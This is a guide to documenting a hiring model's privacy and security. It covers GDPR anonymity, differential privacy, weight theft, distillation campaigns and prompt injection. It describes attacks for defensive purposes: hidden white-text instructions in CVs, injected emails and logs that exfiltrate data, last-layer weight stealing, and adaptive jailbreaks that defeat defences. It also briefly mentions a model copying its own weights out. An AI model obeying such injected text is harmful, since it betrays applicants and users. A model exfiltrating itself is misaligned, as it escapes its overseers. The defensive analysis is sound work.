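The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to call their models anonymous. The EDPB leaves authorities to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model can qualify only if, for every person whose data was used in training, the likelihood that someone could extract that data directly from the model is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably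 likely to use, including people who were not meant to have access.

The test protects every person, so the company's good result for phone numbers planted only once does not settle the matter.

The EDPB lists documents that an authority should ideally check:

- the impact assessment, or the decision that none was needed, and any advice from the data protection officer;
- the measures taken to make people harder to identify, with the threat model behind them and details for each data source;
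- evidence of resistance to attack, including the ratio of training data to parameters, and test reports that state who tested, when, how and how thoroughly;
- what the developer told deployers and the people concerned about the remaining risk.

The applications contain about 200 million tokens, so the model has about 40 parameters for every token it was fine-tuned on, which gives it ample capacity to memorise the text.

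A good test result is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the testers tried. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if no one has extracted personal data from the model.

### The French regulator's method

The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) turns the EDPB's test into a procedure. A developer first looks for signs that a model may have memorised personal data, such as names in the training set, rare or duplicated records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and fine-tuning on personal data without a formal privacy guarantee. The hiring model shows all of these signs. Their absence would not prove that a model is anonymous.

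In most cases the developer must then attack its own model, beginning with easy methods. Once an attack recovers personal data, the developer can either stop and assume that the same attack could recover every kind of data in the training set, or continue with harder attacks to find out which kinds are exposed. Stopping saves money, but the hiring company would have to assume that disclosed disabilities are as easy to extract as phone numbers.

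A developer can also argue that a system is outside the GDPR even if the model inside it is not anonymous. For this argument to work, users must have no realistic way to reach the weights, and the whole system must be tested against attacks. Contracts that forbid extraction can support technical measures but not replace them. The hiring company might try this argument for employers who receive only a ranking. It would help the company very little, because its engineers have access to the weights. Either way, employers would still be handling the personal data of the people they rank.

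If someone later extracts data from a supposedly anonymous model, the CNIL may order the developer to retrain or withdraw it, depending on how serious the incident is. A developer that did a sufficient analysis, documented it and responded properly may escape blame if the attack depended on an unforeseeable advance. Developers therefore have a practical reason to date every test and name the methods it used.

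### If the training was unlawful

If a developer trained a model on personal data without a valid legal basis, the consequences depend on whether the data is still in the model and who is using the model.

If the hiring company had no legal basis for using the 200,000 applications, and the model retains some of them, an authority would decide case by case whether selling the rankings is also unlawful. If the base model's developer was at fault, the hiring company must show that it made appropriate checks before using the model. The EDPB mentions checking where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The company's unanswered letter to the developer is partial evidence of such checks, but the company should also record a search for such findings.

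If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, however, the GDPR no longer covers the model's operation, and the original breach should not affect later use. The developer can still face penalties for the breach.

### Court rulings and proposed amendments

In interim proceedings in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts, accepting legitimate interest as a legal basis for the training. That November, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were copies under copyright law. The court did not apply the GDPR, but its reasoning makes it harder to argue that model weights are only statistics.

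The most important ruling for documentation is *EDPS v SRB*, from the EU's Court of Justice in September 2025. The court held that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and somebody keeps the key linking the two, is not necessarily personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The hiring company cannot use this argument for itself while it keeps the original CVs.

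The European Commission wanted to go further in a package of amendments separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's deadlines. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that, under the Commission's proposal, information would not be personal data for a controller that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, and developers could rely on legitimate interest to train AI. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the data protection authorities objected that a definition should state what personal data is, rather than what it is not.

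The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They would keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). An earlier draft had also brought back the provision on legitimate interest for AI (Tar, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, 2026). The campaign group noyb calls the result a set of "massive loopholes for AI" (*AI*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so a record should rely on the GDPR as it stands and date its legal analysis.

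### What differential privacy guarantees

Leakage tests cover only known attacks, but differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including those nobody has invented. The standard definition is:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the randomized training procedure. D is a dataset, and D′ is the same dataset with one record added or removed. S is any set of models that training might produce. The formula means that one record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ.

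Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0, a record would have no effect, and the model could learn nothing. Delta (δ) covers rare outcomes in which the main limit fails. It should be well below one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would still satisfy the definition. For 200,000 applications, δ should be well below 5 × 10⁻⁶.

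To train a model with differential privacy, developers usually calculate how each example would change the weights, shrink any change above a set limit to that limit, sum the changes and add random noise. Software then works out the total ε for all the training steps.

The differential privacy guarantee still holds no matter what people do to the model afterwards. It would protect applicants equally well against someone who stole the weights and an employer with API access.

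### The limit on membership inference

Let S be all the models that would make a membership inference attack answer "yes" about one applicant. If D includes the applicant's record and D′ does not, the two probabilities in the definition are the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves the converse, that a procedure is differentially private if every possible attack obeys this limit and a matching one for "no" answers.

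With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, ε = 2 gives:

7.39 × 0.1% = 0.74%

An attacker this careful could identify fewer than 1 in 100 of the people in the data. At ε = 8, the same calculation gives 298%, which sets no limit. The matching limit for "no" answers caps the rate at 99.97%, so in theory there is almost no protection.

Testers can use the formula to check a developer's claimed ε. An attack with a true-positive rate of 2% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would show that ε is at least ln(20), or about 3, if the testers had enough samples to be sure of both rates. If the developer had claimed ε = 2, there would be an error in its software or its calculations.

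### One record or one person

The guarantee protects whatever the developer counted as one record, known as the privacy unit. If the unit is one application and someone applied five times, the limit on what the model reveals about that person is much weaker, because the epsilons add up. For a model with ε = 2 per application:

| Applications by the same person | ε for that person | Highest true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
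|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | 99.97% |
| 5 | 10 | Over 99.99% |

These are worst cases, and a real attack would usually be much less successful. But a company that advertised "ε = 2" without saying that it applied to a single application would give the people who applied most often hardly any guarantee. It could fix this by limiting the combined effect of each person's applications during training.

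Kairouz and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the epsilons of separate uses of the same data add up, so a model retrained monthly at ε = 2 could reach a total of 24 after twelve versions. Finer calculations may give a lower total, but the record should state the total for all versions as well as the epsilon for the latest one.

### VaultGemma's guarantee and its cost

Google's VaultGemma, the 1-billion-parameter model in which testers found no memorised text, has a published privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and colleagues disclose that the guarantee is weaker for documents that were split into several sequences or repeated in training. Training could use the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately, so ε could be as high as 14 for a short document repeated seven times.

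The privacy protection also made the model less capable. The table compares it with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with GPT-2, from 2019. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

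The biggest loss is in general knowledge, which is unsurprising because noise that hides an individual's phone number also hides facts that appear in only a few documents. Sinha and colleagues put the gap at roughly five years of progress.

Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes less computation than applying it throughout training. This would suit the hiring company because it would protect the job applications, but it would not protect anyone in the base model's training data. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. The record should state which stage of training the guarantee covers.

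### A checklist for reading a guarantee

NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database. To help buyers assess such promises, it published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), also known as SP 800-226. The guidelines arrange the factors in a pyramid, with ε at the top. Nextgov's *NIST issues guidance on a mathematical approach to data privacy* (2023) described its levels when NIST released the draft. Applied to VaultGemma, they lead to questions like these:

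| Level | What to ask | VaultGemma's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Top: the guarantee | What are ε, δ and the privacy unit? | 2, 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ and one 1,024-token sequence |
| Middle: algorithms and correctness | Which method and software produced the figure, and did any step skip the protection? | Published method and Google's public privacy libraries; the tokenizer is not private |
| Base: data collection and access | Who could read the raw data, and did the developer need all of it? | Filtering removed some personal information; no account of who had access |

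The base matters because differential privacy protects only what comes out of training. If an employee could copy the raw applications from an open folder, training with ε = 2 would not protect them.

### Is a large epsilon worth reporting?

Many models need a large ε to remain useful, and researchers disagree about whether such a value still provides a meaningful guarantee. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that one inventor of the method recommends ε ≤ 1 and that another reportedly called ε = 14 pointless. *Differential Privacy* (2014) describes a procedure that publishes a person's record 99% of the time and still satisfies the definition at ε = 14. On this view, using a large ε is worse than not using differential privacy at all, because the label makes weak protection seem strong. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*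 (2025) raises the same concern about the label.

Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, replies that the alternatives are no easier to interpret and have a worse record. She also shows that the same ε can mean different things. Suppose a survey protects people by sometimes replacing their answer with a random one. For a yes-or-no question, recording the true answer 75% of the time gives ε of about 1.1. For a question about which of 3,790 emoji someone prefers, the same 75% rate gives ε of about 9.3.

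Real attackers are also weaker than the attacker in the definition of differential privacy, who may know every other record. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ε = 7.5 in which no practical attack could guess membership correctly much more than 52.5% of the time.

Part of the dispute comes from compressing the guarantee into two numbers, ε and δ. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful*, recommend reporting Gaussian differential privacy instead, which uses one number, μ. It guarantees that an attacker's task is at least as hard as telling whether a single random value came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. At μ = 1.5, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can have a true-positive rate of at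 most 5.6%. The same μ corresponds to ε = 8 with δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, but a reader given only those two figures would have to assume that the true-positive rate could be as high as 99.97%.

A developer should therefore publish ε even when it is large, along with the privacy unit, the result of a membership test and, where the method allows it, μ. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* leaves projects off its main list if they do not publish their parameters and privacy unit, and buyers could reasonably exclude vendors on the same grounds. A large ε cannot by itself support a claim that a model is anonymous.

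### De-identification and unlearning

De-identification removes or replaces details that point to a person. It reduces the harm of a leak, but the remaining details can still identify people when combined. Cyffers cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87.1% of people in the 1990 US census. A CV without a name still lists employers, job titles and dates, and few people share the same list. The company can truthfully say which fields it removed and how many missed details a check found. It should call the result "pseudonymised" or "de-identified", and reserve "anonymous" for data that has passed the legal test.

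Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a record. The method determines what a developer can claim. A developer who retrained the model from a clean starting point can state that the new version never used the record. A developer who only adjusted the existing weights can state that particular tests no longer recover the record, though a better attack might. An output filter is not unlearning, because the data stays in the weights. None of these methods affects old versions, backups or logs, so the documentation of an erasure request should list what happened to each.

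### The entry for the hiring model

With invented figures, the privacy entry could read:

| Subject | What the company did and found | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for training | Legitimate interest; assessment dated 9 March 2026 | 12,000 applications of unknown origin, whose owners the company cannot show it informed; it will remove them before the January retraining |
| Health data | Deleted disability fields; a hand check of 500 applications found 4 that still mentioned a disability in free text | At that rate, about 1,600 in the whole dataset; no Article 9 exception identified for them |
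| Impact assessment | Completed on 20 March 2026; updated after the November leakage test | Has not yet consulted applicants |
| Base model | Found no ruling against its developer in a search on 10 November 2026 | Legal basis for its training data unknown |
| Status of the model | Not anonymous: testers with the weights recovered planted phone numbers | Names and addresses untested |
| De-identification | Replaced names with codes; phone numbers remain in the text | Work histories can still identify people |
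| Differential privacy | Not used in the version on sale. A trial of private fine-tuning reached ε = 8, δ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ and μ = 1.5, counting all of one person's applications as one unit; agreement with recruiters fell from 81% to 74% | No mathematical limit on leakage; the company will repeat the trial in June 2027 |
| Erasure requests | 14 received; deleted the applications and logs, retrained from the base model and replaced the recovery version | One backup from August, due for deletion on 31 December 2026 |

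Below the table, the company should add a statement for applicants:

> We trained this model on past job applications, and it may have memorised parts of some of them. If you send us a CV you submitted before, we will check whether it is in our data and test whether the model can reproduce your contact details. If you ask us to erase the CV, we will remove it from the data and retrain the model without it.

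## Recording how the model is protected from theft

Someone who broke in and copied the hiring model's weights could run the model without the company's filter or query limits. A competitor could instead train its own model on the rankings that the API returns.

The record needs a separate entry for each kind of theft. Stolen weights are an exact copy of the model, including any applications it has memorised. A model trained on the API's rankings is an imitation, and would contain applicants' data only if the API's answers did. The defences also differ, because encryption doesn't stop anyone from copying the model through its API, and a limit on queries doesn't stop an administrator from copying the weights to a memory stick.

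### RAND's five security levels

If a record describes the weights only as "securely stored", readers can't tell which attackers the storage would stop. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, provides a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies, and matched five security levels to five kinds of attacker:

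| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
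| 5 | The same agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Even level 5, the highest level, does not guarantee that a model is safe from theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in May 2026 to turn level 5 into detailed requirements, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

RAND's scale covers only the copying of weights, not tampering, outages or misuse of a legitimate API, so a developer at level 3 may still have no defence against poisoning. RAND also assumes very large models, whose weights are easier to monitor because they take up terabytes. The hiring model takes up only 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it would fit on a memory stick or could be sent out over a connection of one gigabit per second in about two minutes.

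RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. It cites Meta's Llama in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Meta had shared Llama with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer for its leak. A list of the copies on a company's own servers would not have covered either route, so the record should also list any copy that a partner, contractor or tester holds.

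Some secrets are much smaller than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to technical know-how, which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The hiring model's hidden ranking instructions may be only a page long, so the record should also state who can read them.

### What leading developers claim

Developers rarely claim to have reached a particular RAND level. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, recommends levels 2 to 4 depending on what a model can do, but recommending a level is not evidence of having reached it. Anthropic uses its own scale. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced ASL-3 protections, which were meant to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers, but not states or the most sophisticated insiders.

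Outside reviewers have little information about how well laboratories protect their models from theft. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that the laboratories' actual security level is "not publicly stated anywhere" and can offer only a personal estimate. The speaker adds that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold model weights, although this is becoming less common.

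A developer should therefore give two levels of protection, the one it aims for and the one an outside tester found. If nobody outside the company has tested the protection, the second should read "not assessed".

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has the most detailed official list of protections for model weights. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed the code. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta has not signed. The chapter covers models with systemic risk, so it doesn't bind the hiring company, but a small company can use it as a template.

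Under Measure 6.1, the developer sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. The Code doesn't prescribe a RAND level. If the goal leaves out state attackers, a reader can ask why the developer doesn't expect them.

Appendix 4 lists the protections. The table gives the main ones, with details that would let a reader check each:

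| Protection | What the Code specifies | Details worth recording |
|---|---|---|
| Register of copies | Every device and location where weights are stored | Number of copies, date of the last count, and any unlisted copies it found |
| Encryption | At least 256-bit security in storage and transport; decryption only into temporary memory | Where the keys are and who can use them |
| Limited access | Named people and software only, with a check at least every six months | Number of people, and how many lost access at the last check |
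| Insider checks | Background checks, training and tests of staff integrity | Whether the checks cover contractors |
| Outside review | Independent reviews, attacks by testers, and rewards for people who report flaws | Who tested, for how long, and what they managed to copy |

The Code includes the model itself among possible insider threats. It requires developers to run models in isolated environments to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights to an outside system.

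A developer can avoid the provision on independent reviews by judging its own expertise adequate, because the provision applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate". The developer may also replace most of the listed protections with others that achieve the same objective.

Measure 7.3(3) covers what the developer tells the AI Office in its Model Report. The report must describe:

- the Security Goal;
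- all the protections in place;
- how they meet the goal, including how far they follow standards or guidance such as RAND's report;
- the justification for any replacement.

The developer also attaches reports from outside security reviews if confidentiality agreements allow it.

Appendix 4 contains very little about data. One line, under insider threats, calls for "checking training data for indications of tampering". The appendix doesn't cover the extraction of training data through a model's outputs, and it uses "data leakage" to refer to flaws in software that has access to the weights. A developer could therefore meet every item without running an extraction test, and a Model Report can't replace separate entries on poisoning and leakage.

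The Code exempts a model from all these security measures if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because a thief could download the stronger model instead. But the Code doesn't define "inferior", and a model can be worse than the open model at biology and better at hacking. A developer that relies on the exemption should name the open model and publish the comparison.

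The reasoning doesn't work for personal data. Some open model is surely more capable than the hiring model, but it doesn't contain the hiring company's 200,000 applications. The company should base its level of security on what a thief could learn from the weights as well as on what the model can do.

### How to copy a model through its answers

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. It involves collecting inputs, sending them to the original model (the teacher), saving its answers, and training a second model (the student) to give the same answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a model without permission is called model extraction.

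The hiring model would be unusually easy to copy because a competitor can download the same base model and needs to reproduce only what the company added by fine-tuning.

A student model can learn more from a more detailed answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked its model, Claude, to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer. Anthropic now gives users only a summary of the reasoning. The hiring company faces a similar choice, because explaining each ranking through the API would help a copier more than returning only the order. But rejected applicants have good reason to want explanations, so the company should record what the API returns and why.

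### The 2024 attack on a model's last layer

Distillation copies behaviour, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered some of the actual weights of commercial models. A language model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

*z* = *W* × *x*

Here *x* is the internal list, *W* is the layer's table of weights, and *z* is the list of scores. Suppose *x* has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Each answer then has 100,000 scores, but they can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. An attacker who collects the scores from slightly more than 4,096 queries can use standard linear algebra to work out the length of *x*. The attacker can also recover *W*, but without knowing which coordinates the model uses internally.

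"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The estimated cost of the same attack on gpt-3.5-turbo was under $2,000.

In the example above, *W* has about 410 million weights, or 5% of an 8-billion-parameter model. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) reports that nobody has extended the attack to deeper layers, and argues that the obstacle is the limit on what an outsider can observe, not the lack of a clever technique.

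This attack poses little risk to the hiring company, because its API returns no token scores and anyone can already download the base model's last layer. A developer whose model is fully private should record whether customers can see token scores or probabilities.

### Large-scale copying in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

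In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million. The periods overlap, so the figures should not be added. Anthropic now names seven laboratories.

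In a joint advisory that month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six companies. OpenAI accused Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba did not immediately comment in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China's foreign ministry rejected the US advisory (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). In its reply, the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies also use on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures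 (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*).

Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate. It objects to the fake accounts and the lack of permission. The ministry's reply, as Xinhua reports it, doesn't mention either.

Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations, but it hasn't published the underlying logs. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers said in July that there was no evidence for the US claims about the model.

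A company needs logs to prove that someone copied its model, but the hiring company's logs contain CVs. The hiring company could delete the CVs on schedule and keep only the query counts and the evidence that connects accounts.

### Why a limit per account tells readers little

Suppose a developer allows each account 1,000 queries a day. A copier with 200 accounts could send this many in 30 days:

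1,000 × 200 × 30 = 6,000,000

Real campaigns could have stayed within such a limit. The averages below come from dividing the reported exchanges by the reported accounts and days:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | About 26 |
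| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of success. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

Someone may be able to copy a model without having an account. Anthropic accuses another laboratory, SenseTime, of buying transcripts from vendors who had recorded other people's exchanges with Claude. A recruitment agency could sell its CVs and rankings to a competitor in the same way, so the hiring company should record whether its contracts forbid such sales.

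These figures would tell a reader more than the limit does:

- **Queries needed for a useful copy.** The company can train a copy on its own model's answers and measure how often the two agree. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.
- **Most queries from any group of linked accounts in a month.** The record should also explain how the company links accounts, for example by payment card, internet address or timing.
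- **Use compared with need.** NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing usage with the subscription and watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum. An employer with 12 vacancies has no obvious reason to rank 40,000 CVs.
- **Time to detection.** This runs from a campaign's first query to the block, and includes how many queries got through.
- **False alarms.** A large recruitment agency may look like a copier.

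The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, which would make the stolen data less useful. In a hiring service this could do harm, because a genuine employer suspected by mistake would receive wrong rankings of real applicants. The company should instead block the account or question its holder, and record that it never alters rankings for this purpose.

Copying a model can also violate people's privacy. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent their own users' conversations to Claude, and that some of these conversations included names and email addresses. Anyone copying the hiring model would need many CVs, and might use some from people who had never agreed to it.

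### Open-weight models

Nobody needs to steal a model's weights once the developer has published them. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model, and the Code's security measures no longer apply once the weights can be downloaded.

The concern then is that someone can download the model, remove its refusals or plant a backdoor, and upload the altered copy under a similar name. The developer can't see who is running that copy. According to NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, the success of take-down requests depends partly on a model's size and use, because large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. An 8-billion-parameter model can run on a single graphics card at home, so take-down requests would probably achieve little.

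Some altered copies, such as the hiring model, are made without malicious intent. The developer of an open model should record the official download pages, the hash and signature of each version, any harmful copies it knows of, and a contact for reporting others. Anyone who publishes an altered version should record which version they started from, what they changed, and which safety tests they repeated afterwards.

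If the hiring company released its fine-tuned weights, it couldn't recall the copies, so it could no longer fully carry out an applicant's request for erasure. It should therefore base the decision to release them on leakage tests run with the filter off.

### The entry for the hiring model

With invented figures, the entry on theft could read:

| Subject | What the company did and found | What remains open |
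|---|---|---|
| Security goal | RAND level 2, set in May 2026 | Organised criminals, states and the company's own administrators |
| Copies of the weights | Seven: five servers, the recovery version and the August backup. A count in October found an eighth on a laptop; deleted | Copies made before download logs began in March |
| Encryption | 256-bit in storage and transport; keys held in a separate service | Weights are readable in memory while the model runs |
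| Access | Six people; checked in June and due again in December | Four of them are administrators who could copy the weights |
| Outside review | A contractor spent ten days in September trying to copy the weights. Failed from outside; succeeded with an administrator's password. Second approval for downloads added in October | Not retested; administrators can switch the approval off |
| API output | Order of applicants only; no scores, explanations or token probabilities | The order alone is enough to train a copy |
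| Copying test | Copies of the base model agreed with the product on 72% of pairs of applicants after training on 10,000 ranked CVs, and on 85% after 50,000. The base model alone managed 55% | A competitor may have better methods |
| Query limits | 50,000 CVs per account a month; alert at 100,000 across linked accounts | One account could make the 85% copy in a month without exceeding its limit |
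| Alerts in 2026 | Three, all from genuine recruitment agencies; median time to review, two days | Unlinked accounts, and customers who sell their records despite the contract |
| Altered copies | Fine-tuned weights never published; base model checked against its developer's signature | Anyone can alter and republish the base model |

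## Reporting tests against manipulated inputs

A job applicant can attack a hiring model without access to its weights or an account on the system. The company's software passes the text of every CV to the model, so every applicant controls part of its input.

### Adversarial examples and prompt injection

An adversarial example is the altered input in an evasion attack. The best-known ones are photographs with tiny changes that make an image classifier name the wrong object. An attacker who has the model can calculate which small changes move its output furthest, while one without it can try variations and keep the ones that work. For instance, an applicant might discover that replacing one job title with a near-synonym lifts a CV 30 places in the ranking.

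In prompt injection, the attacker puts an instruction in the model's input. For example, a CV might include a line in white text instructing a hiring model to rank that CV first. A recruiter can't see the line against the white page, but software that extracts text from the file usually ignores colour, so the model receives the line with the rest of the CV and may follow it.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes three ways attackers find prompts that jailbreak a model. People wrote the earliest attacks by hand. Later attacks used the model's internals to search for effective strings of characters, which look like gibberish. In the third method, a second language model writes a prompt, reads the target model's reply and revises the prompt. This method requires no access to the target's internals and produces ordinary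 sentences, so a filter that looks for gibberish would miss them.

### How prompt injection exposes data

Hidden text in a CV mainly threatens the ranking of applicants, because that ranking is all the hiring model returns. An assistant that can read a mailbox can also leak private data. SecurityWeek gives the example of an attacker who emails the user instructions that can make the assistant send sensitive data to the attacker or reveal the user's calendar. The attacker doesn't need to break into the mailbox, because the assistant already has permission to read it.

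Files, web pages and retrieved documents can carry instructions in the same way. *The Trifecta*, from the security company Tenable, describes three flaws the company found in Google's Gemini assistants, which Google has since fixed. One let an attacker inject instructions through log entries that an assistant later read. Servers routinely log what visitors send, so outsiders can write to logs, which few people expect. Another flaw exposed users' saved information and location through the browsing tool.

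These attacks steal data that a model can look up while it is running, so a model can leak emails from a mailbox even if it has memorised none of them. The documentation should therefore list every source of text the model reads and who can write to each one.

### One model, four success rates

A reader would learn little if the hiring company wrote only that its model "blocks 99% of prompt injections", because an attack's success can depend on the environment, the number of attempts and the safeguards. In figures that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards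 and 57.1% with them.

All four figures describe the same model, and a developer could truthfully publish whichever looked best. A success rate is useful only if the developer also records which attacks were used, where they came from, whether the attackers adapted to the defence, how many attempts they had, and which safeguards were on.

The record must also define a successful attack. A CV might rise a few places because the model's rankings vary from run to run. The hiring company should rank each CV with and without the hidden line, and count the attack as successful only if the CV rises by more than this variation.

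### Repeated attempts and clean results

The earlier formula for repeated extraction attempts also applies here. At 1% per independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A model that "blocks 99%" of manipulated inputs would probably let at least one through if an attacker tried 100 times, or if 100 applicants each tried once.

Attempts are often not independent. If they were, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would give a 98% chance of at least one success within 20 attempts, but the attacks on Opus 4.6 had reached only 78.6% after 200. This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so extra attempts mostly succeed where earlier ones already had. Developers should therefore measure the success rate at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from the rate at one.

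The 3/*n* rule, applied earlier to leaked phone numbers, also covers tests in which no attack succeeds. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that all 300 would fail. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

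In a fixed test, the testers run a ready-made set of attacks. In an adaptive test, they study how the defence responds and change their attacks to get around it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports how much results can differ between fixed attacks and attacks adapted to the defence. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences tested. Two of these defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human testers also found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

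*A Layered Input-Output Defense* credits earlier work on adversarial examples by Tramèr and colleagues with establishing that a defence must be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and adapts to it.

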